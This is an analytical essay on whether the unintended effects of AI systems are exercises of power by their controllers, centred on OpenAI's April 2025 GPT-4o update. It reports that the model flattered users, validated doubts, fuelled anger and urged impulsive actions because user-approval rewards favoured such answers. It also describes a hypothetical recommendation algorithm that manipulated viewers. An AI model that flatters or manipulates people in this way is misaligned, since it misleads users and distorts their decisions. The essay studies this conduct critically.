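# Whether the unintended effects of a deployed AI count as an exercise of power by those who control it

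## The question, the terms and a first case

AI systems often affect people in ways that nobody planned. A company trains a chatbot to be helpful and finds that it flatters. A supermarket chain uses a program to rank job applications, and the program gives lower rankings to people who took years off to care for a parent, although neither the chain nor the firm that built the program had considered carers. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether the people who control a system exercise power over those it affects in these ways. Some think they do, whatever they intended. Others think power consists in bringing about what one intends, so unintended effects don't count.

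Whether we call an effect an accident or an exercise of power changes what the people affected can demand. A tenant whose flat is flooded by a burst pipe wants to know who neglected the pipe and who will pay for the carpet, while a tenant whose landlord changes the locks asks what right he had to do it. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that when some people exercise power over others, objections arise even before we consider the results. It may reduce people's freedom, it puts them in an unequal relation however well the stronger party treats them, and it may let a few people settle terms of life that everyone has to share. In Lazar's view, good results can outweigh these objections but cannot fully answer them, because the powerful must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to act at all. An accident raises questions about harm, care and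 repair rather than authority, so a company that has fixed the fault and compensated the people it hurt has done most of what anyone can ask.

Some readers will think it unnecessary to decide whether an unintended effect counts as an exercise of power. A chatbot's flattery misleads a user just as much either way, and someone who judges only by outcomes can assess the harm directly. Lazar considers this view and rejects it, though his reply will persuade only those who accept at least one of his objections. Calling something an exercise of power does not imply that it is wrong. A teacher who marks an exam exercises power over the pupils, usually with every right to. Whether one can decide that something is power before judging it morally is itself disputed, and the article *Power and Luck* places this dispute at the root of the long disagreement over how to study power.

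A version of the question has reached the courts. In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they allege that the chatbot's design makes it agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage users to trust it. The states have not proved this, and OpenAI described the flattery of one 2025 version as unintended. Consumer-protection law has its own tests and doesn't depend on a philosophical definition of power, but the same distinction between design and accident arises in both settings.

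### Controllers and power

An AI system usually has a developer, the organisation that trains it and decides on its release, and a deployer, the organisation that uses it on or for other people. In the hiring example, the software firm is the developer and the supermarket chain that screens applicants is the deployer. Where the difference does not matter, "controllers" refers to both. The term describes their position and does not imply that they can steer everything the system does.

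"Power" has two common uses. "Power to" is the ability to bring about an outcome, as a good swimmer has the power to cross a lake. "Power over" is the ability to affect what another person does, thinks, can choose or has, as a parent can send a child to bed. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in a passage reproduced in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power* (2013), held that these are different ideas, because "power over" always relates one person to another, while a person may have the power to do something entirely alone. Pansardi (2012), in *Power to and power over*, disagrees and treats them as two aspects of a single concept, since "power to" also refers to social relations. The dispute is less sharp for AI, because once many people rely on a chatbot's answers, an engineer's power to change those answers is also a power over those people.

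People can also have a power without exercising it. A football referee who could send a player off but never does still has that power throughout the match. Suppose he collides with a striker and breaks up an attack. He has power over the players and has changed the course of the game, yet hardly anyone would say that he exercised a referee's power in doing so. Showing that somebody holds power and caused an effect is therefore not enough to show that the effect was an exercise of that power. This distinction is easy to miss in writing about technology. Lazar observes that the ability to structure how billions of people see the world involves extraordinary power even if the designers had no particular intention to shape anyone's behaviour. That claim is about the power designers have, and it leaves open whether each effect their systems have on people counts as a use of it.

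### Four grades of effect

Effects differ in how they relate to what the controllers aimed at and knew when they acted. The first case is a town council that puts speed humps on a residential street.

| Grade | Aims and knowledge at the time | The speed humps |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The controllers aimed at the effect or chose it as a means | Cars slow down, because the humps jolt anyone who drives fast |
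| Foreseen but not aimed at | They expected it and went ahead, without wanting it or needing it | Ambulances take longer to get through |
| Foreseeable but unforeseen | They did not expect it, but could have discovered it with the knowledge and methods of the day | Drivers switch to a parallel street past a school; a traffic study would have predicted it, and the council never ordered one |
| Not foreseeable at the time | Nothing then available would have revealed it | Years later a new kind of navigation service steers lorries around the humps and through a village |

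An unintended effect is any effect in the lower three rows. The jolt belongs in the top row because the humps work by jolting drivers, even though no councillor wants the discomfort for its own sake.

The borders between these grades are less sharp than they look in a table. An employee may expect an effect that the managers never hear of, and the developer may foresee one that the deployer does not. People also tend to foresee risks rather than certainties. A councillor who thinks that traffic might move past the school is somewhere between expecting it and missing it. The grade can also depend on how the effect is described. Someone may intend customers to like a product without intending what makes them like it.

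"Unforeseen" and "unwanted" are separate properties too. The council foresaw the slower ambulances but did not want them. If children start to play in the quieter street and neighbours get to know one another, the council may be delighted without having foreseen any of it. AI systems also have welcome side effects. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that Brandon Estrella, a marketer from Arizona, says OpenAI's model GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt. Whether or not anyone at OpenAI expected such conversations, nobody there had reason to regret this one. A test for the exercise of power that considers only harm would miss this case, even though the model's influence on him was very large.

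### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was also at the centre of an episode that shows how hard it can be to grade an effect. OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs the service, so it is both developer and deployer. In late April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made its answers markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to seek a person's approval at the expense of truth or usefulness. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the much longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

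According to the April post, the update was meant to improve the model's default personality so that it would feel more intuitive and effective across many tasks. The May post describes how engineers make such an update. They take a model that has already been through its basic training and train it further on ideal answers written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the engineers adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some signals concern correctness or safety, and others concern whether users like the answer. The relative weight of each signal shapes the model's final behaviour.

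OpenAI's April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of a user and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when the company examined it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new signal probably added to the sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also seemed to worsen it in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. In its April post, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

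Before release, OpenAI put the candidate model through its usual checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of test questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and tracks their ratings, preferences and usage to guide the decision. Those users seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. No launch evaluation measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work had not become part of the release process.

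For the remaining check, informally called a "vibe check", internal experts spend time with each new model and report how it behaves. Some testers said that this model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI maintains that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing. The company chose to rely on the good numbers over a few subjective misgivings, a decision its May post called "the wrong call".

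OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's own words, to reduce the effect. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The update was in general use for roughly four days, in a milder form for part of that time.

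OpenAI said that the model's answers in those days went beyond compliments to validate doubts, fuel anger, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments on sycophantic AI more generally, which suggest that such answers change what people think and plan to do. Participants who had dealt with a sycophantic system were less likely to say that they should apologise or change their behaviour, and more likely to believe they were in the right. The experiments did not measure the April update, but they make it reasonable to treat flattery as the kind of effect that "power over" concerns. Lazar also points out that a slight influence on each person can add up to a great deal of power over a population, and OpenAI counted 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

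### What rests on OpenAI's word

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had criticised the April post as "relatively thin". He welcomed the May post as far more detailed and compared it to the reports that engineers write after an outage. The added detail does not confirm OpenAI's account, however. The posts do not give test scores, the size of the user trial or the weight of any reward signal. OpenAI is the source for what went into the update, how the pieces combined to produce flattery, and what the offline evaluations covered.

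Other parts have support from elsewhere. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that weekend's complaints and the withdrawal as they happened. The best check on events inside the company is Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval. Four employees confirmed that users in the trial preferred the new version. They also said these users were more likely to come back to it daily, which OpenAI's posts leave out.

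The reporters' account of the testers' warnings does not fit well with the company's. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the version felt off, and three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If so, some people at OpenAI had correctly identified the problem before release. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but a judge should not treat the company's statement that the problem "wasn't explicitly flagged" as settled. The same article reports that OpenAI was already working on tests for sycophancy, and that its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. It also quotes Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, as saying that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was speaking of training chatbots to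 keep people coming back, so her remark is not evidence about this particular update.

The withdrawal did not end the flattery either. OpenAI returned to a late March version, which it described as more balanced. Yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among them. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. They do not link these cases to the version that ran for four days in April, and no one should without further evidence. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the successor GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds.

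### Three questions for a judge

To decide whether OpenAI exercised power over its users in those four days, a regulator, an ethics board, a journalist or anyone else has to ask three questions.

The sociologist Max Weber tied power to carrying out one's own will, which raises the question of whether OpenAI willed the flattery. The company wanted people to like the model's answers and rewarded the model when they did, but its own rules discouraged flattery.

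The political theorist Steven Lukes also counts unintended effects as an exercise of power, provided that the agent could have found out about them. Some of OpenAI's testers were uneasy, but its metrics were favourable and none of its launch tests checked for the fault that mattered.

The philosopher Peter Morriss distinguishes having an ability from exercising it. OpenAI could change how ChatGPT spoke to hundreds of millions of people, and on 24 April it began to release a version that spoke to them differently. Was OpenAI exercising that ability, as a referee does when he reaches for his card, or was the change more like a referee accidentally running into a striker?

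## Did the controllers will the effect?

Whether OpenAI willed the flattery of April 2025 depends on what we count as a will and how closely an outcome has to match it.

### Weber's definition

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship "will be in a position to carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on.

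"Probability" translates the German word *Chance*, so the definition describes a capacity, like the referee's power to send a player off, and does not specify when somebody exercises it. To get the will test, we have to add that if power is the chance of carrying out one's will, people exercise it when they use that chance and get what they willed. Weber came close to this step in his account of rule, the kind of power that works through command and obedience. Treiber (2022), in *On the Critique of Ivan Szelenyi’s Reception of Max Weber’s Sociology*, quotes a passage in which rule exists when the "manifest will" of the rulers is meant to influence what others do and does influence it.

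Power can be exercised without meeting resistance. The words "despite resistance" suggest otherwise, but the German text, in Weber's *Grundriss der Sozialökonomik, III. Abteilung, Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft* (1921), has the milder *auch gegen Widerstreben* ("even against opposition"). Treiber warns that readers have often misunderstood this phrase. Overcoming resistance only makes it easier to see whose will prevailed. So the fact that users in OpenAI's trial preferred the flattering version of the chatbot does not show that OpenAI had no power over them.

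How the power works doesn't matter either. According to Weber, any personal quality or combination of circumstances may put someone in a position to impose his will. He mentions good looks and skill in debate as sources of influence. A large market share or control over a model's training could also put someone in that position, so acting through a machine doesn't rule out exercising power.

The word "will" limits which outcomes count as exercises of power. Suppose a landlord raises the rents in a street to earn more, the older tenants leave, and the bakery they used to visit closes. He carried out his will by raising the rents, but he had no will about the bakery. Treiber insists on this "intentional character" of power and cites the philosopher Volker Gerhardt, who holds that we experience power "as if an intention is operating in it". But feeling that there is an intention does not establish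 what anyone intended. A user whose foolish plan a chatbot has just praised may well feel that somebody wants something from him, just as a commuter who misses three buses in a row may feel that the bus company has a grudge against him.

Weber knew that authority can have effects far beyond what a person in authority commands. He observed that schools influence which forms of speech people regard as correct, and that official languages have helped to form separate nations, as in the separation of Holland from Germany. He does not claim that any schoolmaster or official willed a Dutch nation. It is more natural to read these remarks as describing what authority leads to than as hinting that power extends further than will, since he did not change his definition of power.

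Some of the strictness of Weber's condition may also come from translation. *The four dimensions of power* (Haugaard, 2020) points out that the German *Macht* has a narrower and more coercive sense than the English "power". English readers who find the condition too demanding may be thinking of a wider concept than the one Weber defined.

### The bank and its borrowers

In another part of *Economy and Society*, Weber contrasts domination through authority with domination through what he calls a constellation of interests. A large bank can set its lending terms because its borrowers have nowhere else to go. It claims no right to obedience, and the borrowers are formally free but accept the terms because they need the money. In the text on types of authority, Weber says that a big bank does not have authority over other banks merely because it can force them into a cartel. It would have authority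 only if its managers could give orders that the other banks obeyed simply because they were orders. He adds that the transitions are gradual, with many steps between ordinary debt and debt slavery.

An AI company is more like the bank than like an army officer, because OpenAI cannot command anybody to use ChatGPT. A student uses it because it saves an evening's work, and a small firm builds a product on it because rival products seem worse. Both then have to accept whatever changes OpenAI makes.

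In this second kind of domination, a will can reach people without commands, and even without the powerful party knowing who they are. But the bank still wants borrowers to accept its terms, and they do. Suppose that every restaurant in town drops its more adventurous dishes to show the bank a steady income. The bank's position has made the town's food duller, but no banker wanted or considered that, and Weber's example gives no reason to call it the bank's will.

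Replacing "will" with "interest" would count too much as power. A wet summer serves an umbrella maker's interests, but he does not exercise power over the people who get rained on. One might try the replacement because Weber's bank pursues its interests, and an effect can serve those without anyone intending it. It would also give the flattery a better chance of counting, because users in the trial came back more often.

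### Why count only intended effects?

Bertrand Russell made intention even more central than Weber did. In *Power: A New Social Analysis* (1938) he defined power as "the production of intended effects". He inferred that power comes in amounts. If two people have similar desires, and one achieves everything the other does and more, that person has more power. On this view, an unwanted effect is a sign of too little power. OpenAI set out to improve ChatGPT's personality and had to withdraw the result within days, so it failed to produce what it intended. That is a fair description of what happened to OpenAI, but it leaves out the users, whose conversations changed whether or not OpenAI wanted them to.

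The political scientist Robert Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Haugaard rephrases this so that A *causes* B to do it. This small change can hide the disagreement over whether power requires intention. Getting somebody to leave a party involves aiming at his leaving, but I can cause him to leave unintentionally by bringing a dog when I don't know he is allergic to it.

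The sociologist Dennis Wrong gave the best-known reason for counting only intended effects as power. In *Power: Its Forms, Bases and Uses* (1979) he defined power as the capacity to produce "intended and foreseen effects on others". He argued that people influence one another whenever they interact, and that if all of this influence counted as power, we would not need a separate word for power. A man whose yawn makes another train passenger yawn has not exercised power in any sense worth studying.

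An essay in Forma de Vida uses "power" in the wider sense, so that a bee flying close to someone's face has power over him, measured by how much he flinches. This usage is intelligible, but it is too broad for a regulator who asks who exercises power over chatbot users, because it would include everything that makes them flinch. The essay gives purpose a larger role in coercion. An experimenter who uses an attractive smell to lure a rat through a maze coerces the rat. Nobody would be coercing it if it made the same movements through a city's rubbish to reach the same smell, so only the experimenter's purpose distinguishes the two cases.

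Wrong's argument shows that we need some way to separate power from other social influence, but not that intention is the only way. We could also exclude the yellow coat because its effect is trivial, or because the woman has no particular control over what her colleagues buy. Neither reason would exclude a change to a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. The dispute was already well established when Wrong's book appeared; D. M. White had published *Power and Intention* in the *American Political Science Review* in 1971.

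### One act under several descriptions

Even if only intended effects count, we can't say what the controllers intended until we choose a description of what they did, because the same action can be intentional under one description and not under another. In a passage that Forma de Vida quotes, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe lists several descriptions of one action: sawing a plank, sawing an oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise, making a great deal of sawdust. The man with the saw may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it belongs to Smith. He then saws the plank intentionally but does not intentionally saw Smith's plank, even though these are the same action.

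OpenAI's engineers trained GPT-4o on user ratings. We can also accurately describe this as training for user approval and, because users sometimes approve of flattery, at least in part as training for flattery. The company plainly intended to train on ratings and for approval, but by its own account it did not intend to train for flattery. Aiming for approval did not in itself mean aiming for flattery, because the link between the two depended on the people who gave the ratings. If they had marked down every answer that flattered them, the same procedure would have trained the model to be blunter.

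This way of thinking can be abused, since a company can always fall back on a harmless description of what it did. Forma de Vida responds with Anscombe's example of sawing a plank. If your sawing wakes the baby, you cannot escape blame by telling yourself that you intended only to saw the plank. Anscombe rejected the idea that people settle their intentions by making a little speech to themselves. Better evidence of intention comes from the reasons people gave before they acted, what they measured, and what they would have regarded as failure.

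The question about failure is especially useful. People at OpenAI would have thought the plan had gone wrong if users had disliked the new answers, but not if the update had raised users' ratings without any flattery. So the company aimed at approval, not flattery. Likewise, the council meant the speed humps to jolt drivers but not to slow ambulances. It would have been delighted if ambulances had kept their speed, but the humps would have been useless if they hadn't jolted drivers.

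OpenAI's case is less clear because flattery may be too much of something the company did want. A cook who salts soup intends it to be salty but not inedible. OpenAI wanted a personality that felt more intuitive, and it may have hoped for some added warmth. There is no agreed point at which warmth becomes flattery, so a judge may find that OpenAI willed a mild form of the effect but not the extreme one.

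The other is that OpenAI left the means to the training process. A sales manager might forbid his staff to lie to customers but pay them only for what they sell, and never listen in on a call. If they start lying, he can say he forbade it, but they can answer that he paid them only for sales. OpenAI similarly had written rules against flattery and reward signals that turned out to favour it. The rules are evidence that the company did not will the effect, but no launch evaluation checked whether the model followed the rules against flattery, so they are weaker evidence than enforced rules would be.

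### Are foreseen side effects willed?

The council in the speed-hump case knew that ambulances would take longer. Some philosophers would say that it therefore intended the delay. Henry Sidgwick proposed in *The Methods of Ethics* that we should treat a person as intending all the consequences he foresees as certain or probable. This view has some merit, because the council could have refused the humps but chose them knowing that they would cause delays.

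Anscombe disagreed. In *Intention* (1957), she imagined a man who pumps water into a house and finds out that someone else has poisoned the supply. If he carries on because pumping is his ordinary job and he wants his pay, he knows he is supplying poisoned water, but on her account he does not supply *poisoned* water intentionally, because the poison plays no part in his reasons. She did not think this made him innocent. If someone had hired him specially to deliver the poison, he could not plead that he was just doing his job.

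Anscombe's view fits Weber's definition better. We say that people carry out their will when they get their way, and a council that regrets slowing the ambulances has not got its way by doing so. If the drivers found a quicker route, the council would not block it to keep them slow.

However, the council could still have exercised power over the people who need ambulances. Suppose they objected at a public meeting and the council outvoted them. It would then have imposed its decision on them against their resistance, as Weber described. The council willed the humps, and the humps caused the delay. People who suffer a foreseen side effect are often subject to a decision that the controllers did will, and they can object to that decision without proving that anyone wanted the side effect.

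Ordinary usage seems at first to support Sidgwick. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published an experiment with 78 people in a Manhattan park. Half of them read about a company chairman whose vice-president proposes a programme that will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman says that he does not care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. The other half read the same story, except that the programme would help the environment, and the chairman did not care about that either. In the first group, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent of the second group said he had helped it intentionally.

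The two chairmen are equally aware of the side effect and equally indifferent to it, so neither knowledge nor desire explains the gap. Knobe found the same pattern in a second experiment with 42 people. In one version, a lieutenant sends soldiers to take a hill without caring that the move will bring some of them into the enemy's line of fire. In the other, the move takes some of them out of it, and he is just as indifferent. When the soldiers ended up in danger, 77 per cent called the effect intentional, compared with 30 per cent when they ended up safe. People also blamed the characters a good deal for bad effects but praised them very little for good ones. Knobe concluded that whether we call a side effect intentional depends partly on whether we think it is bad.

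This can teach a judge something about how juries and newspaper readers assign intent. If a chatbot company's managers heard that an update would make users more gullible and released it anyway without caring, most people would probably say that they had misled users intentionally. Far fewer would say the managers had intentionally made users kinder if that were the predicted effect. But these are guesses based on a story about a factory-style side effect, and the story differs from OpenAI's account of April 2025, in which nobody plainly warns the decision-makers.

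Knobe's result does not settle whether foreseen effects are willed. He asked whether the chairman acted "intentionally". In later studies, people were much less willing to say that the chairman had the *intention* of harming the environment, and having an intention is closer to Weber's "own will". Knobe also didn't ask about power. If our judgements of intention follow our judgements of harm, they are a poor guide to power, because power can also do good, as Brandon Estrella's story suggests.

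### Manipulation that nobody planned

If flattery is a form of manipulation, perhaps the effect was intended after all, because philosophers usually hold that manipulators intend to influence their victims. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives the usual view that manipulators intend, consciously or not, to get somebody to do something, and show too little concern for that person as an agent. The article then describes an imaginary engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm that suggests videos and advertisements, measuring interest by how long people watch and how often they click. After training, the algorithm shows Americans of every political leaning far-right videos calling for insurrection and advertisements for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic, while others are appalled but cannot look away. The engineer did not foresee this.

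These viewers seem to have been manipulated, even though the engineer was not trying to manipulate them and the algorithm has no intentions. One response is to drop the requirement of intention and count any influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making as manipulation. An example from Cardiff University shows that this definition is too broad. Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has influenced him without engaging his reason, but has not manipulated him.

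The article therefore adds a second condition, that the behaviour must exist partly because it tends to influence people in this way. The algorithm shows the videos because they keep people watching, whereas the stranger's face would look the same whatever its effect on Daniel. Much of this account of manipulation without intention fits the GPT-4o update. If OpenAI's early assessment is right, the model flattered people partly because flattering answers had won approval. It is less certain that the flattery bypassed users' judgement. Deserved praise can give someone a reason for confidence, but praise from a model that praises good and bad plans alike does not.

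Even if the flattery was manipulative, the designers may not have been the manipulators. Cardiff University identifies the algorithm itself as the manipulator and asks companies to take precautions before they release such systems. A company is therefore responsible for its precautions, but that responsibility does not make it a manipulator.

OpenAI set up the process that rewarded flattery, but that doesn't settle whether its engineers intended the flattery. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober distinguishes the feature a process selects for from features that come along by accident. In a child's toy, balls of different sizes fall through holes, and only the smallest reach the bottom. All the smallest balls happen to be green, but the toy sorts them *for* size. In the GPT-4o update, flattery was more like size than colour, because the flattery itself attracted some of the approval. This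 tells us which feature of the answers made a difference in training, but not what the engineers had in mind. No one has shown that they knew the process would reward flattery when they set it up. A designer who discovered the flattery and kept the system because the flattery worked would be in a different position, since its effect on users would then be the designer's reason for keeping the system.

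### The verdict on the update

By the will test, OpenAI exercised power over ChatGPT's users when it changed the model's personality so that they would like its answers more. It intended this effect and, judging by the trial, achieved it. It did not exercise power by causing the model to flatter them, feed their anger or encourage them to act on impulse, because none of this carried out its will. The evidence for this second conclusion is the company's rules against flattery, its stated aims and its withdrawal of an update that users had rated well. The withdrawal is the strongest evidence, although OpenAI acted amid public ridicule and we cannot know whether it would have done the same without that pressure.

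Reports from inside the company suggest that some staff suspected or expected the flattery, but expecting an effect is different from willing it, so the reports do not overturn this verdict. The company's knowledge that users in the trial returned more often is harder to reconcile with it, since a company may want exactly that. A document showing that the managers knew flattery was bringing people back, and released the update for that reason, would reverse the verdict, because flattery would then have been their chosen means. Outsiders seldom see such documents, which is a practical weakness of a test that depends on what controllers had in mind.

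Many people will object that requiring an effect to be willed rewards carelessness. The less a company thinks about what its system might do to people, the fewer effects count as willed. A company that tests for flattery, finds a little and decides that users will enjoy it has willed the flattery, while a company that never tests for it has not. Yet the careless company's users may be worse off, and they depend just as much on its decisions.

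A defender of the test can reply that people can be to blame for harm even when they did not exercise power in causing it. A driver who looks at his phone and knocks down a cyclist has not exercised power over her in any ordinary sense, but he still owes her damages and may go to prison. We call this negligence, and we blame him for failing to take care. Calling such a failure an exercise of power would add nothing to the blame, and it would blur the difference between a company that overlooks its AI's flattery and one that sells it. The defender can also deal with controllers who avoid testing their AI because they are afraid of what they would find. They chose not to know, and courts often treat such people as if they had known.

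This reply is convincing about harm. The cyclist wants compensation and a safer road, and she can demand both without a theory of power. But she does not face the same driver every morning, whereas ChatGPT's users return to a service whose character one company can change overnight. Some of them may ask, as Lazar would, what right OpenAI has to shape their conversations, and an answer based only on negligence does not address that complaint.

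## Could the controllers have known?

We can stop rewarding carelessness by counting its effects as exercises of power too, as Lukes (2005) does in *Power*. Under his test, a company gains nothing by failing to look for them. The book reprints his 1974 essay and adds two chapters in which he defends some of it and corrects the rest.

### Effective, operative and successful power

In the 1974 essay, Lukes admits that "exercising power" usually suggests an individual who consciously sets out to affect others. On page 42 he drops both assumptions, so a group can exercise power, and so can someone who does not realise they are doing it. One of his reasons is that English has no better phrase. That alone would be a poor reason to change what a phrase means, but he also has a reason that concerns responsibility.

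On pages 42 and 43 he separates three senses of the phrase. Suppose a head teacher moves the start of the school day from nine to eight, and one family stops having breakfast together. If they would otherwise have carried on, she has exercised power over them in the *effective* sense, because she made a difference to what they did. Now suppose the father's employer also moved his shift to eight in the same week. Either change alone would have ended the breakfasts, so we cannot say that either made the difference. The head teacher and the employer still both exercised power in the *operative* sense. An exercise of power is *successful* only when the result matches the agent's wishes. The head teacher succeeded if pupils were at their desks by eight, as she wanted, but she had no wishes about anyone's breakfast.

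The will test requires success, which Lukes treats as only one kind of exercise of power. In his terms, the flattery by OpenAI's model was not a success, but it may still have been an effective exercise of power.

If a chatbot and a brother-in-law both tell a man that his plan to open a restaurant is brilliant, and either alone would have persuaded him, the company behind the chatbot is not excused under the definition used here just because the brother-in-law would have persuaded him anyway.

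### What would have happened otherwise

When we say that A exercised power over B, we imply that B would otherwise have done something different. Lukes uses "do" broadly to include what people think, want and feel (pp. 43–44), so a change in someone's opinion of his own poetry counts.

Claims about what people would otherwise have done are easy to check when there is open conflict. If a tenant wants to keep a dog and the landlord makes him give it up, we know he would have kept it without the landlord. Flattery produces no conflict, and the users in OpenAI's trial liked it. When there is no conflict, we need another reason to think people would have behaved differently, and an account of how the agent changed their behaviour.

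Lukes finds an example of both in a study by the political scientist Matthew Crenson, who compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against the pollution in 1949. Gary, where US Steel dominated, didn't act until 1962. The comparison suggests what people in Gary might have done without US Steel, even though the company achieved its effect mostly by doing nothing. The comparison isn't conclusive, and Lukes concedes in a note that the correlations were rather low when Crenson compared 51 cities.

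An AI company can make a cleaner comparison, because it can give two versions of a chatbot to similar groups of users in the same week. But the measures OpenAI describes from its own trial can't show whether anybody came to think more highly of a bad plan or less highly of a friend. Those changes matter most for the claim that OpenAI had power over what people thought.

### The drug company and the cigarette makers

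Lukes distinguishes three ways in which people can be unaware of what they are doing (p. 53). They may not know their real motive, like a manager who thinks he rewrites all his assistant's letters to help her but really wants her to depend on him. They may not know how others interpret what they do, like a professor who glances at the clock and doesn't realise that the student takes it as an order to leave. Or they may not know the consequences, like a council that moves a bus stop without realising that an old man can no longer get to the hospital.

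Hidden motives raise only the familiar difficulty of proving what someone "really" wanted, and Lukes sees no particular problem with misinterpretation. He finds unknown consequences much harder. The GPT-4o update is a case of unknown consequences, if we accept OpenAI's account of it. A critic who suspects that the company secretly wanted people to depend on ChatGPT is making a claim about its motive, which the will test can already handle.

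Lukes compares two cases (p. 54). In the first, a drug company markets a dangerous drug, but its scientists and managers do not know it is dangerous. He says their ignorance does not refute the claim that the company exercises power over the public, even the power of life and death, because they could have taken steps to find out. In the second, cigarette companies sell their product before anyone even supposes that smoking might be harmful. Lukes denies that they exercised this power, because he thinks there is no point in talking of an exercise of power when the knowledge was not available.

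The early cigarette makers lacked a reason to investigate whether smoking was harmful more than they lacked a way to do it. With enough clerks and patience, one of them could have recorded how long smokers and non-smokers lived, well before anybody suspected harm. The drug company had a reason to investigate, because everyone knows that medicines can be dangerous.

Lukes puts his condition in two ways that give different answers here. He asks whether the agent could be *expected* to know, which depends partly on whether there was any reason to look. He also asks whether the agent *could have found out*, which seems to depend only on the methods of the day. By that second standard, a critic could argue that the cigarette makers exercised power too. Combining the two is more sensible. An effect is foreseeable if what people knew at the time gave the agent some reason to look, and if the methods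 of the time would then have revealed it.

On this reading, the flattery looks more like a drug's side effect than the early harm from cigarettes, because people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk before the release. After the event, OpenAI wrote in its April post that desirable qualities in a chatbot, such as trying to be supportive, "can have unintended side effects", but this does not show what anyone at the company expected beforehand.

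An industry might try to exploit the condition by making sure that nobody studies its products, so that it can say the knowledge was not available. But Lukes allows that a group can exercise power when its members could have organised themselves to act differently. So if five companies could have paid for a study together, and had reason to, the lack of a study does not excuse them.

Some theorists would call unintended effects luck. *Power and Luck* quotes the political scientist Keith Dowding, who holds that luck "enables some to get what they want without trying" and is not power. If a council puts a bus stop outside a bakery and sales double, the baker is lucky. On this view, OpenAI may merely have been lucky that users in the trial came back more often, and the people who received bad advice may merely have been unlucky. Lukes replies on page 110 that such cases may be luck, but may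 also be among the most effective and insidious forms of power. Foreseeability is a reasonable way to distinguish luck from power. The baker had no say over the bus stop, but a drug company that could have tested its drug can't reasonably blame the poisoning on bad luck.

### Why responsibility matters

Lukes gives the other reason for widening the phrase "exercising power" on pages 57 and 58. He argues that when we say somebody exercised power, we also hold that person at least partly responsible for what followed. That makes little sense unless the person could have acted differently and either knew the consequences or could have discovered them, so we should say that somebody exercised power only when both conditions hold.

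Lukes compares this with the sociologist C. Wright Mills's distinction between power and fate. Mills called events fate when they are beyond the control of any group that is compact enough to identify, powerful enough to decide and able to foresee the consequences. If people everywhere slowly start to write like chatbots because they read so much chatbot prose, that may be fate, since thousands of companies, schools and employers contribute to it. One company made the GPT-4o update and could decide whether to release it, so only its ability to foresee the consequences is in doubt.

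People also disagree about whether someone could have acted differently. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, a dialogue on power (Hayward and Lukes, 2012), Lukes discusses the flooding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Senior Pentagon officials said the constitution was an obstacle to sending combat troops without the governor's consent. A Michigan sheriff sent food, water and a rescue team despite his own governor's plea to wait for formal requests. Lukes concludes that the limits of an agent's power are a matter of judgement and often contentious.

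A company that says competition forced it to release a model is in the Pentagon's position, and a rival that held back would be like the sheriff. OpenAI did not make this excuse for GPT-4o in its May post.

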